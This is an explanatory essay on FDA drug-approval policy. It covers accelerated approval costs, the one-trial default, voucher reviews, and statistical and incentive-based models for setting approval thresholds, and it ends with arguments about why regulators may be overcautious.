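This comparison is stricter than the one Philipson and colleagues made for the user-fee law. They counted company profits as a benefit, while Naci and colleagues counted everything Medicare paid as a cost. Much of that money was profit, since most drugs cost far less to make than to buy, so early access looks better for society as a whole than it does for Medicare. But when an insurer spends money on a drug that does nothing, it cannot spend that money on other care.

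Three of the researchers' assumptions also affect the result:

- They assumed no gain from drugs without survival data, which leaves out any drug that works like imatinib.
- When they couldn't tell which cancer a prescription was for, they credited it to a use with a survival benefit, which makes the gain look larger.
- They assumed that without accelerated approval each successful drug would have arrived on the day of its regular approval. But a company that could not sell a drug early would have had more reason to finish its trial quickly.

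A test of the last assumption limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, and the cost fell to about $179,000 per life-year. It probably fell because trials of the best drugs tend to finish soonest, so the limit mostly removes later sales of weak drugs. Accelerated approval would therefore cost less per life-year if companies finished their trials on time.

### How long failed drugs stayed on sale

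Companies have become quicker to confirm drugs that succeed. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, studied cancer approvals from 1992 to 2024 and found that the median time to regular approval had fallen from 4.3 to 2.3 years.

Drugs that fail later trials can keep their approval for years. The FDA gave bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, accelerated approval for breast cancer in February 2008. Later trials found that it did not lengthen life, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not revoke the approval until November 2011. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. It failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023.

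About 30,000 Medicare patients in the study by Naci and colleagues received a drug, at a total cost of $2.9 billion, for a use that a company later withdrew. Such patients made up a quarter of those with early access in 2020. At the end of 2022, Congress made withdrawal easier and let the FDA require companies to start a confirmatory trial before approval. These changes should shorten the delays, but the drugs in these studies came too early to show whether they have.

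A withdrawal also shows that the system can correct a mistake. Once a drug has regular approval, the FDA has a harder time making the company finish further trials or removing the drug from sale. Liu told RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that companies then have little incentive to study whether patients benefit, because a study might find no benefit.

This explains why some researchers think the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a July 2026 *JAMA* study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals for additional uses of existing drugs, based on surrogate endpoints. In those cases the FDA accepted weaker evidence without requiring companies to confirm it, which accelerated approval would have done. Using accelerated approval instead would give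 patients access just as early and require companies to find out whether the drugs work.

### What a second trial adds

Using a surrogate changes what researchers measure, while running a second trial lets them check whether the first result was luck. A useless drug usually has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of passing one trial, and requiring a second cuts that to 1 in 1,600. The requirement also typically cuts an effective drug's chance of passing from 90% to 81%.

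The table applies these odds to 1,000 drugs that reach their final trials.

| Share of candidates that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One | 90 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 10% | Two | 81 | 19 | 0.6 |
| 30% | One | 270 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 30% | Two | 243 | 57 | 0.4 |
| 50% | One | 450 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 50% | Two | 405 | 95 | 0.3 |

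If 10% of the candidates work, the second trial keeps out about 22 useless drugs and nine effective ones. If 30% work, it keeps out 17 useless drugs and 27 effective ones. The two numbers are equal when about 21% work.

The 30% rows are probably the most realistic. If 30% of candidates worked and each faced one trial, about 29% would pass, and the FDA says 25% to 30% of drugs get through Phase 3. The match is rough because some drugs fail for safety or business reasons.

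If approval became cheaper, companies might also put weaker candidates into final trials, so a smaller share of the drugs tested there would work. If that share fell from 30% to 10% with one trial required, the share of approved drugs that are useless would rise from 6% to 20%.

One large trial can be more likely than two small ones to pass an effective drug. Suppose a company puts all the patients it would have split between two trials into one, and must meet a standard that a useless drug would pass only 1 time in 1,600. The chance of approving a useless drug is then the same as with two trials, but an effective drug passes about 91% of the time instead of 81%. The advantage of two separate trials is that if one research team chooses the wrong patients or makes an error in the data, an independent team is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

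### The one-trial default

In February 2026, the FDA's leaders announced that one pivotal trial would be the default for approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) justify the change by arguing that the old arithmetic assumes companies test inert substances at random. They say companies now usually know how a drug acts in the body and can check whether it changes the right biological measurements. In the table's terms, they claim that the share of candidates that work has risen, so a second trial now does less good.

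They also argue that two trials offer no protection if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong thing, and that the FDA can examine one trial more carefully than two. They would still ask for two when a drug's mechanism is unclear, the single trial has a weakness, or the result depends on a surrogate or short-term outcome.

Flecainide, the last exception, had a convincing mechanism and suppressed irregular heartbeats as its makers expected. A convincing mechanism makes a drug more likely to work, but it cannot replace a trial that measures deaths.

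#### How much would change?

The FDA's one-trial policy would change little for many drugs, because about 60% of recent novel drugs already had only one study. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* puts the figure at 66% for 2024. Kristen Hege, a former cancer drug executive, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

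According to The Independent, Janet Woodcock, the former head of the FDA's drug centre, supported the scientific argument and expected the main effect to be on common diseases. Mistakes with drugs for these diseases also affect the most people. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, warned that even one large trial of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol may not show all its benefits and risks.

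Juan Hincapie-Castillo, who studies drug safety at the University of Pittsburgh, worries that fewer patients will take a drug before approval. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, giving it to another 3,000 people in a second trial raises the chance of seeing at least one case from about 26% to 45%. He told The Scientist that he did not expect the change to put unsafe drugs on sale, but he said it would push more of the research into the years after approval. Under accelerated approval, companies have not always finished that research promptly.

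Sheila Mathias, the chief scientific officer of a small drug company, told the same magazine that the policy could cut companies' costs but would give them only one chance to get the trial right. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician who studies drug regulation, asked why the FDA would give up power when it could already accept one trial whenever that made sense. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, thought the number of approvals based on one study might not rise much. He thought the real change was that the FDA would now have to explain why one trial wasn't enough, whereas before companies had to explain why it was.

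Prasad's own decisions made the policy harder to interpret. In the week before the announcement, the FDA vaccine centre he ran refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it considered the trial insufficient. The agency reversed that decision on the day of the announcement, after Moderna agreed to run another study in older people.

#### The policy in December 2026

Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary two weeks later. Under the agency's June draft guidance, a single trial generally must be "highly persuasive" or be backed by strong confirmatory evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. In *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), Latham & Watkins, unlike Mondaq, concludes that it does. The firm points out that the FDA dropped its 2019 draft's statement that two trials are more convincing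 than one.

The June draft also lets the FDA accept a weaker statistical standard than the usual 2.5% for some severe or rare diseases, if the company and the agency agree on it in advance. At 5%, a useless drug would pass a single trial 1 time in 20.

The public could comment on the draft until 22 September, and it was still marked "Not for implementation". The agency has lacked a permanent commissioner since May. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. At the start of December the government named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, according to BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection*. One trial is normal practice for many drugs, but the FDA has no final guidance making this the general rule. It is too early to measure whether the announcement has brought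 better or worse drugs to market.

### Reviews in one or two months

Makary also tried to shorten the review itself. In mid-2025 he launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months for drugs that served national priorities, such as filling a large unmet medical need. Companies could submit most of their application before the trial ended, and a team of specialists would then discuss it.

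Supporters said small companies would benefit from a quick answer. Kesselheim replied that the FDA was already the world's fastest drug regulator, and that its reviewers normally reanalyse a company's data from the beginning. He doubted they could do this thoroughly in a month or two, and feared that political goals would influence which drugs got priority.

The FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them by November 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Citing six anonymous sources, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but a spokesperson said work on it was continuing.

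Twelve approvals are too few to judge the safety of such quick reviews. At the usual withdrawal rate of 2% to 3%, the expected number of withdrawals among them is about 0.3, so even triple the risk would probably produce none or one. The possible gain is also limited, because the vouchers save perhaps four to seven months per drug and, like the deadlines in the user-fee law, do not shorten the trials.

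### COVID-19 vaccines

The strongest recent case for faster approval comes from the COVID-19 vaccines. Mulligan, a former chief economist of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, concluded that their accelerated approval had "unprecedented net benefits" because it improved people's health and changed the course of the wider economy. He argues that economists should also count the unproven and possibly unsafe treatments that people use while they wait for an approved one.

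The FDA authorised the first vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and gave it full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up. A half-year delay is therefore a realistic alternative, and a rough calculation shows how it could have cost the United States about a trillion dollars:

cost of delay = (extra deaths × value of preventing a death) + lost economic output

About 250,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in the first half of 2021 even though vaccines were available, so the delay could plausibly have caused 100,000 more deaths. American agencies often value preventing a death at about $10 million, so those deaths would have cost $1 trillion. The economy then produced about $11.5 trillion in half a year. If the delay had kept output 4% lower, it would have cost another $460 billion, for a total of nearly $1.5 trillion.

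The total depends on how we value lives. Most victims were old. If each lost ten years of life and a year of life is worth $100,000, the 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion and the total would fall to $560 billion. That is still about 18 times the largest estimate of the gains from the whole user-fee law from 1992 to 2002, although the two figures are in dollars of different years.

Delay is unusually harmful in a pandemic. Infected people infect others, so a vaccine can protect people who never receive it, and a disease that closes schools and businesses harms people who never catch it. Delaying a heart drug by a month doesn't spread disease or keep schools and businesses closed.

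The same conditions made good evidence quick to collect. The trial of the Pfizer vaccine enrolled more than 43,000 people, many times the usual size of a Phase 3 trial. Because the virus was spreading fast, 170 of them caught COVID-19 in under four months, 162 on the placebo and eight on the vaccine. Chance could practically never produce a difference that large, so the FDA had excellent evidence that the vaccine worked. But it accepted a shorter follow-up than usual, which left more doubt about rare side effects and how long protection would last.

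In March 2020, the FDA gave emergency authorisation to the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for patients in hospital with COVID-19, though only small studies and laboratory results supported it. The agency revoked the authorisation in June, after a British trial with more than 4,700 patients found that the drug did not prevent deaths.

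## How strict should an approval threshold be?

A regulator can't know in advance whether a promising drug will work, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, or fail, as hydroxychloroquine did against COVID-19. But it can estimate how often a given threshold would delay drugs that work or approve drugs that don't, and how much harm each mistake would do. It can then choose the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

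In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made this calculation for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. They concluded that the usual threshold, a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial, is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too loose for prostate cancer. They also pointed out that statisticians took the usual error rates from manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from rejecting a good drug.

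### What goes into the calculation

Suppose half the patients in a trial take a drug and the other half take a placebo. Researchers calculate a test statistic by subtracting one group's average result from the other's and dividing by the standard error, which measures how much that difference varies by chance. The statistic averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number, d, for an effective one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The FDA approves the drug if the statistic is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.96, 2.5% of useless drugs pass.

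Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug either does nothing for the disease or improves the average result by one-eighth of a standard deviation. For a measurement that varies between patients with a standard deviation of 16 points, that is an improvement of 2 points. With n patients in each half, or arm, of the trial,

d = √(n ÷ 2) ÷ 8

so a trial has to be four times as large to double d. The calculation also needs the following inputs:

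- **The odds.** p1 is the chance that the drug works, judged before the trial, and p0 is the chance that it doesn't. The economists set both to 50%.
- **The harm of a false approval.** c1 is the harm to each patient if the FDA approves a useless drug with side effects.
- **The harm of a false refusal.** c2 is the harm to each patient if the FDA refuses a drug that works.
- **The harm of a longer trial.** If the drug is useless, each patient who takes it in the trial suffers c1. If it works, every extra patient delays it for everyone. The economists assume that a trial with 1,000 patients per arm does 4% as much harm, through delay, as refusing the drug altogether.

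They estimated c1 and c2 from a national study of disease in 2010, using one formula for both:

harm per patient = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the condition)

The study weights each year lived with disability by how bad the condition is, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication has one of 0.519. The economists calculated c1 by applying the formula to the harmful effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. They calculated c2 by applying it to the disease the drug is meant to treat.

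### Finding the best cut-off

For a trial of a given size, the cut-off affects only two parts of the expected harm:

expected harm per patient = p0 × c1 × (chance that a useless drug passes) + p1 × c2 × (chance that an effective drug fails)

Raising the cut-off slightly reduces the first part and increases the second. At the best cut-off, these two changes are equal. Each change depends on how likely the test statistic is to land exactly at the cut-off, which is the height of a bell curve at that point. The curve for useless drugs is centred on 0 and the curve for effective drugs on d. At a cut-off of x, the second curve is e^(dx − d²/2) times as high as the first, so the changes are equal when

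e^(dx − d²/2) = (p0 × c1) ÷ (p1 × c2)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

best cut-off = d/2 + ln(p0c1 ÷ p1c2) ÷ d

If the odds are even and both mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is halfway between 0 and d. This cut-off rises when useless drugs are more common or more harmful, and falls when refusing a good drug does more harm.

This result doesn't depend on the details of one study. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) reviews work by several groups of researchers who independently arrived at the same problem of minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. It traces the idea to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the disagreement is about which inputs to use.

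### Pancreatic and prostate cancer

Montazerhodjat and Lo added the harm of the trial itself and looked for the trial size with the lowest total harm. The table shows their inputs and results for two cancers.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the disease | 22,670 | 3,709,700 |
| Harm of a false approval, c1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Harm of a false refusal, c2 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
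| Best trial size, patients per arm | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Expected statistic for an effective drug, d | 2.83 | 4.34 |
| Halfway point, d/2 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| Adjustment, ln(c1 ÷ c2) ÷ d | −0.82 | +0.08 |
| Best cut-off | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Effective drugs that fail | 1.2% | 1.8% |

(The rounded inputs give 0.60 for pancreatic cancer, while the economists' own figure is 0.587.)

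The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

If, after the trial, a drug has a probability q of working, approving it does an expected harm of (1 − q) × c1 and refusing it does q × c2. Approval is therefore better whenever q is greater than c1 ÷ (c1 + c2). This threshold is 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. Under this rule, the FDA would approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if the trial result was nearly ten times as likely to come from a useless drug as from an effective one.

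For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best false-approval rate was above 2.5%. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 14.6% for lung cancer and 3.3% for coronary heart disease. It was below 2.5% for prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive lung disease. Where the FDA still asks for two successful trials, a useless drug has only about a 0.06% chance of approval, which is lower than the best rate for any of the 25 diseases.

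The economists also calculated how harmful a false approval would have to be to justify the usual rule. A trial that passes 2.5% of useless drugs and 90% of effective ones is the best choice only if c2 is about 0.02, which means a false approval is about three times as harmful to each patient as a false refusal. That ratio may be reasonable for a mild illness, but it is hard to defend for a fatal one.

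#### How much the wrong threshold costs

We used the economists' inputs and formula for pancreatic cancer to calculate the expected harm of different rules. The next table shows harm per 1,000 patients, with a death counted as 1.

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | The trial itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.9% threshold, 1,027 patients per arm | 10 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| 2.5% threshold, 1,027 patients per arm | 1 | 68 | 16 | 85 |
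| 2.5% threshold, 2,100 patients per arm | 1 | 6 | 33 | 40 |
| Approve every drug without a trial | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

For pancreatic cancer, with the trial size unchanged, the usual 2.5% threshold causes nearly three times as much harm as the looser one. A larger trial removes most of the difference because fewer effective drugs fail, but patients wait longer. For prostate cancer, tightening the threshold from 2.5% to 1.2% reduces the harm by only about 0.2 per 1,000 patients. So the claim that the FDA is too strict about pancreatic cancer matters much more than the claim that it is too loose about prostate cancer.

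The last row of the table shows that, on these inputs, approving every pancreatic cancer drug without any trial would do less harm than applying the 2.5% rule with the best possible trial. Few doctors would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to check which inputs lead to it.

### Testing the assumptions

#### Is a refused drug as bad as the disease?

The input that most favours a loose threshold is c2, the harm of refusing an effective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have been a cure. But they also assume that the drug's effect is only one-eighth of a standard deviation, and most new cancer drugs add only months of life.

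If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c2 would fall from 0.71 to 0.071, almost the same as c1. With 1,027 patients per arm, the best cut-off would rise to 1.41 and the best false-approval rate would fall from 28% to about 8%. That is still about three times the usual 2.5%, so the usual threshold would still be too strict for pancreatic cancer, but by less. For diseases such as coronary heart disease, where the best rate is only slightly above 2.5%, the same change would make the usual threshold too loose.

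#### Are the odds even?

The economists chose even odds because doctors should normally run a randomised trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better. They add that the FDA often has more information than even odds reflect and should use it.

The results depend heavily on the odds that a drug works. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working, they report, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of ineffective drugs would pass. Such a trial is hardly worth running, because by the arithmetic in the last table it leads to a total harm of about 31 per 1,000 patients, compared with 28 if the FDA approved everything without testing.

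The threshold should be stricter when fewer candidate drugs work. FDA figures for late trials suggest that perhaps 30% do. With the trial size unchanged, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer would then be roughly 19%. It would fall to about 9% if only 10% of candidates worked, and to about 1.4%, which is stricter than the usual rule, if only 1% did.

#### Does a drug either work or not?

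Real drugs have a range of effects. A pancreatic cancer drug with half the assumed benefit, tested on 1,027 patients per arm, would pass about 80% of the time with a cut-off of 0.59, but only about 29% of the time with the usual cut-off of 1.96. The usual cut-off therefore rejects far more drugs with modest benefits than the calculation suggests, though each of those rejections does less harm. Grieve extends the method to cover a range of possible effects.

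Using one number for a whole disease causes a similar problem. Prostate cancer has a low c2 partly because millions of men live with it for years. But a man whose prostate cancer has spread and stopped responding to treatment is in much the same position as a patient with pancreatic cancer. The economists acknowledge that some of their categories cover many different diseases and say that subtype data were not available. A regulator using this method should set the threshold for the patients who would take the drug.

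#### Is every useless drug harmful?

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that every ineffective drug has side effects, which they describe as a worst case. Some ineffective drugs are harmless, and accounting for them would lower c1 and make the best threshold even looser.

On the other hand, c1 leaves out wasted money and the harm to patients who miss a better treatment. That harm is probably small for pancreatic cancer, which has few good alternative treatments, but for breast cancer or diabetes it could be larger than the harm from side effects.

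### How companies respond to the threshold

The calculation so far treats the set of drugs tested as fixed. But companies know the threshold when they decide which drugs to test. If a useless drug has a 28% chance of approval, a company might test it in the hope of getting it approved.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, work out how strict a threshold has to be to prevent this. A company pays C for its late trials and earns R if the FDA approves the drug. If the false-approval rate is t, testing a drug that the company knows to be useless brings an expected profit of

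t × R − C

This is positive whenever t is greater than C ÷ R. A regulator should therefore keep the false-approval rate below C ÷ R, as the economist Aleksey Tetenov showed in 2016. Companies have plenty of weak candidates. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug they submit to Phase 3 trials.

A tiny change in the threshold can greatly change the quality of approved drugs. Suppose a trial costs 1 and approval earns 100, so that C ÷ R is 1%. One company in a hundred has a promising drug, with an 80% chance of working, and the rest have drugs they know are useless. With the threshold just below 1%, only the promising drugs enter trials, and about 3% of approvals in this example are false. At 1%, the other companies start running trials too, and about 93% of approvals are false.

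#### Why divide by four?

Bates and colleagues then ask how far below C ÷ R the threshold has to be. Their answer relies on the fact that running a trial reveals something about what the company believes. A company that wants to make money pays for a trial only if the chance of approval is at least C ÷ R. That chance includes the possibility that the drug is useless and passes by luck, which is at most t. So among the drugs that companies choose to test,

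share of approvals that are false ≤ t ÷ (C ÷ R) = t × R ÷ C

If the regulator sets t at a quarter of C ÷ R, no more than a quarter of approvals will be false:

t = C ÷ 4R

The limit applies on average even if companies' beliefs are inaccurate, as long as they make money on their trials overall. The choice of a quarter is a judgement. Bates and colleagues are willing to accept a fairly high share of false approvals because they consider refusing a good drug usually much worse than approving a useless one, for which they cite the 2019 paper by Isakov and colleagues.

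If a drug's late trials cost $50 million and the drug would earn $1 billion, C ÷ R is 5%, so the false-approval rate should be about 1.25%. The next table repeats this calculation for more profitable drugs. The last two columns show a company's expected gain or loss from testing a useless drug if the FDA requires two successful trials, or only one at the usual 2.5% threshold.

| Earnings if approved | Recommended false-approval rate | Profit on a useless drug, two trials | Profit on a useless drug, one trial |
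|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | −$49 million | −$25 million |
| $10 billion | 0.125% | −$44 million | +$200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | +$13 million | +$2.45 billion |

Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule is too strict for typical drugs. For a $1 billion drug, they recommend a rate 20 times the two-trial rate. But even two trials would not discourage a company from gambling on the few drugs that could earn $100 billion.

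The last column applies the same arithmetic to the one-trial policy. If a trial costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing it, useless drugs are worth testing whenever approval would earn more than $2 billion. The conditions the FDA's June draft sets for relying on one trial should bring the real false-approval rate below 2.5%, and this calculation is a good reason to enforce them for drugs with large markets.

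#### How reliable is this rule?

The formula assumes that a useless drug earns as much as an effective one. Bates and colleagues admit that insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with unclear benefits, and that lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation also discourage false claims. If a useless drug earned only a tenth as much, the FDA could set the threshold about ten times as high before companies had a reason to test drugs they knew were useless.

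*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) allows for uncertain earnings and for companies that dislike risk, which are less willing to gamble on weak drugs. It also tightens the earlier limit on false approvals, though for the $1 billion drug the limit falls only from 25% to 24%.

The costs are uncertain too. Published estimates of Phase 3 costs run from a median of about $20 million to an average of $291 million, and the recommended threshold rises in proportion to the cost used. The FDA would also have to predict a drug's earnings before approval, and companies would have a reason to give the agency low estimates.

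#### Combining harm and incentives

The incentive rule conflicts with the harm calculation for pancreatic cancer. With a false-approval rate of 27.9% and trials costing $50 million, testing a useless drug would be profitable if approval earned more than about $180 million. Companies would bring weaker drugs to trial, and a candidate would no longer have even odds of working. If this continued until only 1% of candidates worked, the harm calculation would give a rate of about 1.4%.

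The harm calculation is useful for comparing diseases, but its highest thresholds would probably not last once companies responded. A regulator that wants a loose threshold for fatal diseases also needs to make useless drugs less profitable, for example by limiting sales until a further trial succeeds.

### Manski's alternative

Both methods require some knowledge of the odds, either directly or through a company's willingness to pay for a trial. The economist Charles Manski has studied how a planner should decide when nobody can give credible odds. One rule he favours is minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result that was possible, and the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

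Manski doesn't treat approval as a choice between everyone and no one. Suppose that the regulator lets a share s of patients have a new drug. If the drug turns out to work, the regret is the harm to the patients who went without it, (1 − s) × c2. If it turns out to be useless, the regret is the harm to those who took it, s × c1. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

s = c2 ÷ (c1 + c2)

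With the harms from the cancer example, this approach gives the drug to 91% of patients with pancreatic cancer and 42% of patients with prostate cancer. For prostate cancer, the largest possible regret is 0.029 per patient, compared with 0.05 if the FDA refuses the drug and 0.07 if it approves the drug for everyone. Like spreading savings across investments, splitting patients between the two options avoids the worst mistake however the evidence turns out.

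He has proposed that the FDA apply this idea through adaptive partial approval. A company would get a temporary licence to sell a limited amount of a drug while its trials continued. The FDA would widen access if the results were good and end it if they were bad. It would make a final decision only after trials had measured outcomes that matter to patients. Unlike accelerated approval, the licence would limit how many patients could take the drug, and it would expire, so the company would have to act to keep the drug on the market. In 2015, Montazerhodjat and Lo noted that the European Medicines Agency was pursuing a related idea, adaptive licensing.

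Partial approval has some serious difficulties:

- Patients with the same illness would get different treatment. A lottery would give everyone an equal chance, as a randomised trial does, but many people would find that hard to accept outside a trial.
- Minimax regret gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. If early trials suggest that a drug has a 90% chance of working, ignoring that information will cost lives.
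- A temporary licence lets a company earn money from a drug before it is proven. Unless the permitted sales are small compared with the cost of the trials, this would encourage companies to test useless drugs.

Minimax regret is most useful early, when there is little evidence about the odds. As results arrive, the FDA can estimate the odds and rely more on the calculation of expected harm.

### What the FDA's 2026 draft on Bayesian trials permits

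The calculation of expected harm is Bayesian. It starts with a probability that the drug works and updates it using the trial results. Most drug trials leave earlier evidence out of the final test. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft guidance published in January, explains how companies could use Bayesian methods in a trial's main analysis. The FDA said in its announcement that these methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, because there are fewer patients to study.

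One use of Bayesian methods is to combine a new trial with earlier data. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, which prevents repeated *C. difficile* gut infections, after its maker used a Bayesian model to include Phase 2 results in the analysis of the Phase 3 trial. Companies have also used data from adults to support trials of the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin in children. FDA reviewers accepted this because type 2 diabetes works similarly in adults and children, though it progresses differently.

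Under the draft, a company can define a trial's success as a high enough probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). The company can set this probability threshold to keep the overall false-approval rate at the traditional level. If the FDA agrees in advance that this isn't necessary, the company can instead use Bayesian measures, such as the probability of making a correct decision. Companies have to justify any earlier data they include and test how much their conclusions depend on it.

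The second way is closer to what Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, because their rule can also be written as a required probability, 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. But a required probability doesn't minimise harm unless someone has estimated c1 and c2. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA set up an advisory board of patients, and perhaps doctors, companies and others, to estimate these harms, while FDA officials would still make the decisions.

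Grieve shows that, in a simple trial, if a company includes earlier evidence but must keep the false-approval rate exactly at its usual level, a drug with excellent earlier results needs the same trial result for approval as a drug with no earlier results. Earlier evidence can make approval easier only if the FDA also accepts a higher false-approval rate.

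## Why would a regulator refuse or delay too often?

On many plausible inputs, the FDA's usual threshold is too strict for fatal diseases such as pancreatic cancer. Critics of the agency say officials fear blame, because newspapers and Congress find out when an approved drug kills people, while hardly anyone connects the FDA with the deaths of patients waiting for a drug. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also led the research on review deadlines, thinks instead that the FDA is protecting its reputation for sound judgement, which slowness can also damage once patients organise.

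The critics expect that any body that approves drugs will tend to be too cautious, while Carpenter expects it to be slow with some diseases and quick with others.

### The blame argument

The economist Milton Friedman brought the argument to a wide audience in 1973, when he described Peltzman's study in his *Newsweek* column. In a version quoted by Econlib, he argued that an FDA employee who approves another thalidomide can expect to be publicly blamed and lose their job, while one who rejects a drug that might have saved millions of lives suffers nothing, because nobody will know the drug could have saved them.

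In a second column, *Barking Cats*, Friedman (1973) reported that people in the drug industry had written to him with similar complaints. One correspondent thought better staff would solve the problem. Friedman replied that this was like wanting a cat that barked, because political laws determine how agencies behave as rigidly as biology determines how cats behave (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2013).

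But Friedman also wrote, according to *Quotations*, that the FDA did far less harm before the 1962 law changed its employees' incentives. The law ended approval by default, which made doing nothing the safe choice for officials.

Sam Kazman developed the argument around 1990 in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. He argues that the victims of delay and their families rarely complain because they don't know which drugs are waiting for approval. He quotes Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, who could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. The imbalance was real but didn't last, since Congress held hearings on slow approvals in 1979.

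Kazman's remedy is to publish an estimate of the deaths during each review. His example is misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. These ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, the drug was reportedly 94% effective, and the review took nine and a half months. He concludes that faster approval could have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives.

One estimate of the deaths caused by delaying misoprostol assumes that everyone at risk would have taken the drug and that it would have prevented deaths as effectively as it prevented ulcers. A large trial in the 1990s found that it reduced serious stomach complications by about 40%. Publishing such estimates would make the victims of delay easier to see, but exaggerated ones could pressure officials into approving bad drugs.

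Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, describes seeing the fear of blame firsthand. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, his team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The anecdote is good evidence that regulators fear blame, but the FDA approved the insulin about a month later, so it is poor evidence that this fear causes long delays.

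According to the same essay, a false approval tends to be corrected because patients hurt by a bad drug complain and sue. A false refusal produces no such complaints, so it can last for years even if officials would gladly correct it.

### Three biases

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that psychology, as well as blame, makes the FDA too cautious. They argue that the agency gives too much weight to harm it causes by acting, dislikes unclear risks more than known ones, and undervalues what doctors can learn from using a drug.

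#### Harm from acting

Suppose a patient has a probability s of surviving without a drug. The drug adds i to that probability by treating the disease and subtracts r through its side effects. Someone who minds a death from the drug w times as much as a death from the disease would value taking it at

s + i − w × r

If a regulator gives a death caused by a drug 1.5 times the weight of a death it prevents (w = 1.5), a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% is only just acceptable. The economists prefer to weight the two equally (w = 1), which gives every patient the best chance of staying alive.

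They suspect that the FDA instead sets separate limits for safety and effectiveness. If it refused every drug that killed more than 2% of patients, for example, it would refuse one that saved 20% and killed 3%, but could approve one that saved 4% and killed 1%. They admit that nobody outside the agency can readily observe how it weighs safety against effectiveness, so this is a conjecture.

Their rule also needs a good estimate of i. Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer in the 1990s, and her doctors put the risk of dying from a bone marrow transplant at 4%. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. The couple's reasoning was sound, but later randomised trials found no significant survival benefit from such transplants for breast cancer, so the doctors' guess was probably much too high.

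#### Unclear risks

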